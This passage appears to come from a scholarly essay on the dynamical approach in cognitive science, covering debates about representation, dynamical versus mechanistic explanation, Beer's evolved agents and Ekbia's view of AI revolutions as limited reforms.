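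Van Gelder thought it was a mistake to say that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed of the engine. A correlation between two things does not make one a representation of the other, and the equations explain how the governor works without any reference to representation. The correlation is also imperfect, because if the load suddenly drops and the spindle goes from 50 to 60 revolutions per minute, the arms need some time to rise from 44 degrees to 60. Van Gelder also thought that "representation" was too simple a word for the relation, since the angle and the speed continually affect each other.

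He used the governor as an example of a machine without representations, as the psychologist Tonneau recounts, to suggest that cognition is more like a nonrepresentational dynamical system than a digital computer. He did not claim that the governor thinks.

In 1998 the philosopher William Bechtel disputed this reading of the governor. He argued that Watt included the arms because the valve has to respond to the engine's speed, and the arms rise and fall with the speed in a way that can move the valve. The angle of the arms therefore stands in for the speed, and the valve mechanism uses it in that role. In a 2015 blog post, *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)*, a writer who years earlier had praised van Gelder's account of the governor conceded that Bechtel might be right on one point.

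If a state is a representation because it is used as a stand-in, Bechtel has a good case. The delay in the arms doesn't weaken it, because a thermometer also takes time to reach the right reading and represents the temperature wrongly until then. The automatic door also supports him, because if a signal from the front pad can represent a person to the controller, it is hard to see why an angle could not represent a speed to a valve.

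But on this reasoning the float in a toilet cistern represents the water level, and the claim that minds contain representations starts to look rather weak. Schvaneveldt and Van Orden touch on this problem in *Dynamics or Representational Epicycles?*, their review of a book that Dietrich and Markman edited in 2000 to defend representation and computation against dynamicists and other critics. The contributors used various conceptions of representation to meet the challenge, including some that treat representations as dynamic. The review's title compares this to epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers once used to make their theories fit the planets' movements.

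Anthony Chemero, in a 2000 article that Ekbia also lists, answered by separating two claims that opponents of representation had treated as one. The first is that systems like the governor contain no representations. Chemero defined representations by their function in a system, much as Bechtel had, and thought this claim was probably false. The second is that scientists can explain such systems without mentioning representations, which he thought might well be true. Once we have the equations for the arms and the engine, saying that the angle represents the speed adds little.

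Chemero is right about predicting the governor's behaviour, since the angles of 44 and 60 degrees follow from the equation alone. But someone who finds a broken governor and wants to know why it has arms would learn more from Bechtel.

### Thinking about what is not there

The governor only has to respond to the speed acting on it at that moment. People also think about next year's holiday, a friend in another country, or prime numbers, none of which acts on them in this way. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called problems involving such things "representation-hungry", because it is hard to see how anyone could solve them without some internal state that stands in for the absent thing.

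Even if Bechtel is right that the governor's arms are representations, they are a very limited kind. The governor cannot raise its arms to 60 degrees to find out what would happen at 60 revolutions per minute, in the way that a chess program can work out where a knight could go from a square it isn't on. So explaining the governor without representations would not show how to explain planning or mathematics without them.

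Van Gelder's own example of decision-making involves representation. Someone who compares health plans thinks about illnesses and bills that may never come. In decision field theory, numbers stand for how attractive each plan seems, and the model uses them to arrive at a choice. These numbers are representations, though not symbols in the traditional sense. Van Gelder did not object to this, and suggested that attractors, paths and parameter settings could serve as representations.

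Robert French and Elizabeth Thomas wondered whether attractors were just representations under a new name. Some attractors do represent things. A network might sort sonar echoes by settling into one pattern for underwater rocks and another for mines. If another part of the system uses the pattern to decide whether to steer away, the pattern is both an attractor and a representation. But a pendulum's resting state is also an attractor, and it doesn't stand for anything.

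### Reform or revolution

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that dynamicists needed representations to tell success from failure. A healthy brain and a hallucinating one are both dynamical systems, as are an acrobat and a drunk who keeps bumping into things. To explain why evolution produced animals that mostly perceive their surroundings correctly, a theorist has to distinguish getting things right from getting them wrong. Dennett argued that this requires some notion of information or meaning, which equations of motion do not provide by themselves.

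In his commentary, which appears in Ekbia's bibliography as *Revolution, no! Reform*, Dennett distinguished a hard-line van Gelder, who wanted to abolish representations, from a soft-line one, who wanted to replace crude ideas about them with biologically sounder ones. Dennett thought the hard line was untenable and the soft line was good advice but not revolutionary. Van Gelder protested that he had never taken the hard line, but he still insisted that the dynamical approach was as different from the computational one as soccer is from rugby.

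The evidence on representation favours Dennett, and it supports Ekbia's general verdict that AI's revolutions turn into limited reforms. The dynamical approach's leading philosopher accepted representations, and its main model of decision-making uses them. The approach is more original on computation, because the Haken-Kelso-Bunz model explains features of movement that a table of discrete states leaves out. But nobody has shown that all thinking has such features.

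Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who developed Copycat with Hofstadter, thought that cognitive science needed both dynamical and computational approaches. She compared the dispute between them to one in evolutionary biology. Natural selection explains how organisms change, but not what drives or limits the formation of biological structures. Theories that concentrate on structure address that question, but don't explain change. Similarly, dynamical models of the mind describe change, such as a baby learning to reach or a person moving from uncertainty to a decision, while computational models describe the structure of concepts and beliefs.

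Mitchell pointed out that decision field theory takes attention, preferences, and good and bad consequences for granted. Its equations do not explain how a brain produces them or why people's preferences differ. Traditional computational models usually cannot explain how their symbols arise from anything simpler. Mitchell and her colleagues were studying cellular automata, grids of simple cells that change according to the states of their neighbours, and had found that useful information processing could emerge in them without central control.

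Van Gelder called this research interesting but exploratory, because it had not yet produced experimentally testable models of particular human abilities. That was a fair complaint in 1998, but it applied almost as well to dynamical accounts of planning and writing, for which he had no equations.

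## Dynamical models as science, engineering and a way of talking

Ekbia's prologue applies the three practices to AI as a whole, so their implications for the dynamical approach are largely inferences from his framework.

### Whether the equation explains the fingers

When dynamicists work as scientists, they usually argue for a model by showing that its equation fits the data. In 2000 the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued that a good fit is weak evidence on its own, because a theory with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost anything. Readers also need to know which results the theory rules out, how much the data vary, and whether any plausible result would have contradicted the theory.

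The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model of finger movements does fairly well by this standard. No positive values of its constants a and b make alternation more stable than synchrony. If people had regularly switched from synchrony to alternation as they sped up, the model would have been wrong.

Kaplan and Craver (2011) object in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon only if its elements plausibly map onto the mechanism behind it. Otherwise, they argue, the model only redescribes the phenomenon, however well it fits the data. Nolen (2013) spells out this requirement in *In Defense of Dynamical Explanation*. The model's variables must correspond to the mechanism's activities, properties or organization, and the mathematical dependencies between those variables must correspond to causal relations between the mechanism's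 components.

An account of how a nerve cell releases its chemical signal meets this requirement. An electrical pulse opens channels in the cell's membrane, calcium flows in, and a series of proteins brings a small sac of the chemical to the membrane and opens it. Relative phase is a relation between two movements, not a component in this sense, and the parameters a and b do not stand for any particular nerve or muscle.

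Kaplan and Craver also relied on the familiar point that a falling barometer predicts a storm but does not explain it. In *Mechanistic Explanation in Psychology*, Povich gives Snell's law as a standard case of mere description. The law relates the angles of a ray of light on either side of a boundary, such as the surface of water, without explaining why the light bends.

Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011), in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science*, replied for the dynamicists. They agree that dynamical explanations name no mechanism but deny that they have to. A dynamical explanation shows that a phenomenon could have been predicted from a law-like principle and the local conditions. It also lets researchers predict what will happen in untested conditions, which suggests new experiments. The best models unify apparently unrelated phenomena. Stepp and colleagues say researchers have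 applied the finger equation and its extensions to subjects including attention, intention, learning, speech and sentence processing.

The barometer is a poor comparison in one respect, because turning its needle by hand doesn't change the weather, whereas speeding up the metronome changes how people move their fingers. According to Povich, mechanists and their opponents agree that an explanation should show what would have happened if things had been different. The finger equation does this for changes in pace, but scientists need the mechanism to predict the effect of cutting a particular nerve.

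The argument from unification is weaker. Applying the equation to a new subject often means adding a constant, and each extra constant lets the model fit more results. Every extension therefore needs a new answer to Roberts and Pashler's question about what the theory rules out.

Stepp and colleagues' main example is the daily rhythm that many organisms keep up for a while in constant darkness. Bechtel had explained such rhythms by an internal clock that represents the time of day. In fruit flies, a gene called per leads to the production of a protein that builds up, switches the gene off and then breaks down, which lets the cycle start again. Stepp and colleagues used a pair of equations instead:

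dx/dt = f(x)

dy/dt = g(y) + k(x(t) − y(t − τ))

Here x is the cycle of light and dark, y is the organism's rhythm, f and g describe how each would change on its own, k is the strength of the coupling and τ is a delay. The last term pushes y until its value τ earlier matches the present value of x. If the match is exact, y runs ahead of x by τ. The organism can thus anticipate dawn without containing a model of the sun. When Stepp and colleagues replaced the light-dark cycle with a constant in a simulation, the rhythm died out abruptly or gradually, depending on k. Real rhythms in plants, bacteria and birds fade in both ways.

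This neatly demonstrates that anticipation does not require an explicit prediction. But the simulation used generic oscillators and reproduced the general form of facts that biologists already knew. Roberts and Pashler considered this kind of evidence weak. Bechtel's account includes a gene whose mutations alter the rhythm.

Nolen has a better example, a model of epilepsy by Netoff and colleagues. One region of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, tends to produce seizures, and a neighbouring region tends to produce short bursts of activity. Netoff and colleagues simulated networks that they described by the number of cells, the number of connections per cell, and the proportion of connections that are long-distance. Changing the connections was enough to turn normal activity into seizing and then into bursting, and the result held for three different models of the individual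 cell. The wiring explains the difference between the regions, and most details of the cells are irrelevant to that difference.

Nolen anticipates the mechanist objection that wiring is part of a mechanism's organization. Nolen also mentions the finger equation as a model that may be accurate and well supported without being explanatory. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, likewise defends a dynamical explanation that she argues Kaplan and Craver's framework cannot accommodate, but a good example from elsewhere in neuroscience does not settle whether the finger equation is explanatory.

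Kaplan and Craver pointed out that Kelso himself later studied the brain activity behind the switch, and took this as a sign that he recognized the importance of mechanisms. Lamb and Chemero (2014), in *Structure and Application of Dynamical Models in Cognitive Science*, objected that the resulting brain model is itself dynamical. It treats the cortex as a sheet through which activity spreads, and the auditory, motor and sensorimotor areas as irregularities in it. The model's large-scale behaviour again reduces to an equation for relative phase.

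Much of this disagreement is about the word "mechanism". Lamb and Chemero reserve it for systems that can be divided into discrete components with mostly simple, linear interactions. Povich applies it to any collection of parts whose organized activity produces the behaviour of the whole, even if the parts have no neat boundaries. On Povich's definition, the brain model describes a mechanism. The finger equation alone explains why the switch comes at a critical pace and why the fingers do not switch back, but not how the nervous system brings this about, which the brain model partly explains.

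### Beer's agents and the value of building

Six of Ekbia's nine chapters are named after systems that somebody built, from the problem-solver GPS to the analogy-maker Copycat. The dynamical chapter is called *Mathematical Models*, which suits van Gelder's programme because building plays only a small part in it. A title is slight evidence, though, and *Language Learning* isn't named after a system either, although that chapter deals with networks that people built.

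According to Ekbia, AI's scientific and engineering goals conflict. A dynamicist who writes equations for finger movements avoids most of this conflict because the equations don't have to perform a practical task. But the dynamicist also loses the discipline of understanding by building, since an equation for relative phase can leave out how a participant understands the instructions.

Some dynamicists did build things. In a series of experiments that Povich describes, Randall Beer simulated an agent that moves left and right while circles and diamonds fall toward it. Its task is to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. It has an eye made of seven rays, and when a ray hits an object, the neuron connected to it receives a signal that is stronger the closer the object is. The "brain" is a network of 14 artificial neurons. In the standard form of such networks, each neuron obeys the equation:

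τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

Here yᵢ is the neuron's state, Iᵢ is the signal from outside, wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron j, θⱼ is a constant that shifts how readily neuron j responds, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps each neuron's output within limits. The time constant τᵢ determines how slowly the neuron responds. After a sudden change in its total input, its state moves about 63% of the way to its new level in time τᵢ.

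Beer used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the most successful networks, to produce the agent's strategy instead of designing it himself. The best agent first centres the object in its field of view and then moves back and forth to scan it. If the object is a circle, the scans get narrower until the agent is underneath, but if it is a diamond, the agent breaks away.

To explain this, Beer separated how the object's position in the visual field affects the agent's movement from how that movement changes the object's position in the field. For each point in the field, he worked out the horizontal velocity at which the agent would settle if an object stayed there. He then plotted the paths from actual trials over this map of velocities. The agent kept overshooting the centre because its neurons took time to respond to changes in what its eye detected. The scanning results from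 this lag together with the velocities on the map.

The agent is trivial as engineering, since a short conventional program could tell circles from diamonds. Its scientific advantage is that Beer could inspect every neuron and connection, so the objection that the model names no mechanism is weak. But someone who looked only at the network would miss the explanation, because the scanning depends on how the agent's movements change what reaches its eye. The experiment also doesn't show how people distinguish shapes. By Ekbia's test of whether a project does what its makers claim, the work is promising as long as nobody presents it as a theory of human vision.

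Froese's *On the Role of AI in the Ongoing Paradigm Shift within the Cognitive Sciences* (2007) makes a larger case for such work. It contrasts the Cartesian view, in which the mind builds its picture of the world from basic representations, with a view derived from Martin Heidegger, in which people cope skilfully with a world that already has meaning for them. Each view rests on premises that the other side can reject, so argument alone leads to a stalemate, but AI researchers can build systems on either set of principles and see how well they work. Froese thinks cognitive science moved toward the Heideggerian view partly because older programs had trouble with real-world situations, while robots designed around the interaction of brain, body and world were increasingly successful.

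He then qualifies his conclusion, because researchers can treat any failure as temporary and they interpret results through the assumptions they started with. For example, palaeontologists who believe evolution is gradual may dismiss long periods without change in the fossil record as noise, while those who expect sudden bursts count them as evidence. AI therefore reaches a similar "empirical stalemate". As a remedy, Froese proposes that cognitive scientists study their own experience in a disciplined way.

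Froese's diagnosis is more convincing than his remedy, since he admits that observations of experience also need interpreting. His evidence that intelligence depends on a body has also weakened. It rests on the failures of older programs, but language models now handle a huge range of everyday situations in text without a body or a hand-written stock of facts.

### What dynamicists call things

Ekbia introduces Kelso's wish for a common vocabulary by asking whether a single analytical tool would be ideal, and he remarks that the dynamicists take the question seriously. He doesn't say there whether he does. But in the first paragraph of his prologue he writes that unravelling cognition is beyond "the capacity of any one method", which suggests he doubts that a single tool would be enough.

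The Hume epigraph can be read the same way. Hume expected that whoever mastered human nature could hope for "an easy victory" everywhere else. If Ekbia had his own preference for small, well-understood domains in mind, the epigraph is a warning as well as a compliment. The warning would be unfair to Kelso's laboratory, however, which spent decades on a narrow problem, the coordination of two fingers. The ambition to explain human nature as a whole appeared mainly in statements about what such results meant for the mind.

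A mathematical vocabulary can stay precise when different fields share it. "Attractor" has the same definition for fingers, brain waves and pairs of people, and researchers can check whether a pattern recovers from disturbances as an attractor should. The danger is in giving an attractor a psychological name. Ekbia objects to careless translation in both directions, and here a term from physics might be translated as "decision" or "intention" without justification.

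Suppose that a theorist wants to include the intention to keep one's fingers alternating. An obvious way is to add a term of strength c that pulls the relative phase φ toward π, where the fingers alternate:

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ − c sin(φ − π)

Because sin(φ − π) equals −sin φ, the new term only reduces a to a − c. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, alternation is unstable without the intention and becomes stable once c exceeds 0.2. This is a usable hypothesis about how intention affects movement. But the equation would be the same if c stood for a splint that favoured alternation. If the only evidence about c is that the fingers kept alternating, "intention" is a suggestive label for a fitted number, like the variable names in the program that supposedly understood a shuttle launch.

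A psychological name for a change in dynamics can also be justified if it leads to a prediction that could turn out to be false. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025), Thomas Luo, Carlos Brody and colleagues recorded from hundreds of neurons at once in rats that were judging streams of sounds. At first the sounds largely drove the neural activity. Later the activity mainly followed its own internal dynamics and moved in a different direction. The researchers proposed that this transition is the moment of "commitment", when the rat makes up its mind, and they estimated its time in each trial. If they were right, sounds before that time should influence the choice and later ones should not, and the rats' behaviour confirmed this.

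Philosophers have also accused dynamicists of misusing the word "cognition" by applying it to behaviour instead of to the representations in the brain that cause it. Favela and Martin (2017), in *"Cognition" and Dynamical Cognitive Science*, reply that there is no entrenched conception of cognition as distinct from behaviour for dynamicists to violate. They argue that practising psychologists and cognitive scientists apply the word to a wider range of phenomena than the critics suggest. Favela and Martin accept that some cognition is probably representational and confined to the head, but think that much of it is neither.

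This answers the charge that dynamicists have broken a rule of usage, but it does less for clarity, because readers can easily confuse the accepted meanings of a word. Stepp and colleagues define cognition as the "active maintenance of a robust animal–environment system" through closely coordinated perception and action. They complain, reasonably, that philosophers who build representation into the definition settle an empirical question in advance. But on their own definition, finger-wagging is a clear case of cognition, while someone lying still and working out a proof is a much less obvious case. They say that the definition covers reasoning too, but a reader with the ordinary meaning in mind could easily mistake a result about coordination for one about thought.

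Others sympathetic to dynamicism also think it has not sufficiently addressed what makes something cognitive in the first place. *On what makes certain dynamical systems cognitive* makes this criticism while crediting the approach with explaining some aspects of how cognitive agents work. It rejects definitions based on behaviour and looks for the answer in how a nervous system regulates and preserves its own organization.

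### What became of the revolution

Ekbia claims that almost all of AI's supposed revolutions turn into limited reforms and are absorbed into mainstream AI, where they reinforce old assumptions under new names. The dynamical approach began with what Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, called "revolutionary rhetoric". Ekbia's claim is informative only if some outcome could contradict it. It would be wrong about the dynamicists if they had displaced the computational view or survived as a separate school.

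In 2011 Stepp and colleagues still described dynamicists as a minority, though a substantial and growing one. Beer has since given up the idea of a single dynamical programme. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, he considers the mathematical idea of a dynamical system too weak on its own to be a scientific theory of anything, and dynamical approaches too varied to fit under one "dynamical hypothesis". He wants to combine these approaches with ideas from ecological psychology, neuroscience, artificial life and other fields.

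The mathematics has been much more successful than the manifesto. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, a 2020 review by Saurabh Vyas and colleagues, covers a large body of research on populations of neurons. Its title joins computation and dynamics, which the dynamical entry in Ekbia's table of slogans sets against each other. Luo and colleagues also combine the two. They describe rats as accumulating evidence, which is a computational idea, and look for the dynamics that carry it out.

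Researchers have also applied these tools to language models. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhilin Wang and colleagues had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on. The process tended to settle into a cycle, often alternating between two versions, even when the researchers increased the randomness or switched between models. Such a cycle is an attractor, like the motor-driven pendulum's steady rotation. Here the states are pieces of text, and a digital computer produces each one from the last, so the process can be described as both dynamical and computational.

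This largely bears out Ekbia's prediction, with two corrections. First, he was writing about mainstream AI, which he thought had drifted far from the aim of understanding human cognition, but the approach was absorbed most clearly into neuroscience, where researchers use attractors to pursue a version of that aim. Second, part of it stayed separate, and Kelso and his colleagues were still publishing on finger coordination under the approach's own name in 2026.

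Connectionism, which appears in the same table, is a harder case for Ekbia's general claim. The connectionists of the 1980s held that intelligence was neuron-like computation and had nothing to do with symbols and rules. Networks descended from theirs have since taken over mainstream AI. A theory of ripples and limited reforms would not lead anyone to expect this, although Ekbia did qualify the claim with "almost all".

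### Ekbia on language models

Schuster and Ekbia (2025), in *Language in the Godless Age of AI*, return to the way people talk about machines. They distinguish ordinary, mathematical and sacred dimensions of language. Seventeenth-century philosophers seemed to separate science from theology and concentrated on the mathematical dimension, but Schuster and Ekbia think the sacred dimension persisted in the background and that large language models have brought it into everyday conversation. People have come to think of language as a technology, and of technology as a language through which a perfect intelligence might speak. Schuster and Ekbia trace the quasi-religious debates about AI and transhumanism, the project of overcoming human limits by technical means, to this double confusion.

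Much of this continues the book. In 2008 Ekbia had already objected to careless translation between human and mechanical terms, and had connected AI with religious thought and the quest for immortality. But the role of language has changed. In the book, psychological talk is one of three practices, and a critic can compare it with what a system does. Schuster and Ekbia argue that the meanings of "mind" and "technology" depend on a variety of language games, so the question of how the two are related becomes a question about language. This makes the older criticism harder to apply, because a critic who wants to show that "intention" is a loose name for a number in an equation needs a meaning of "intention" stable enough for the comparison.
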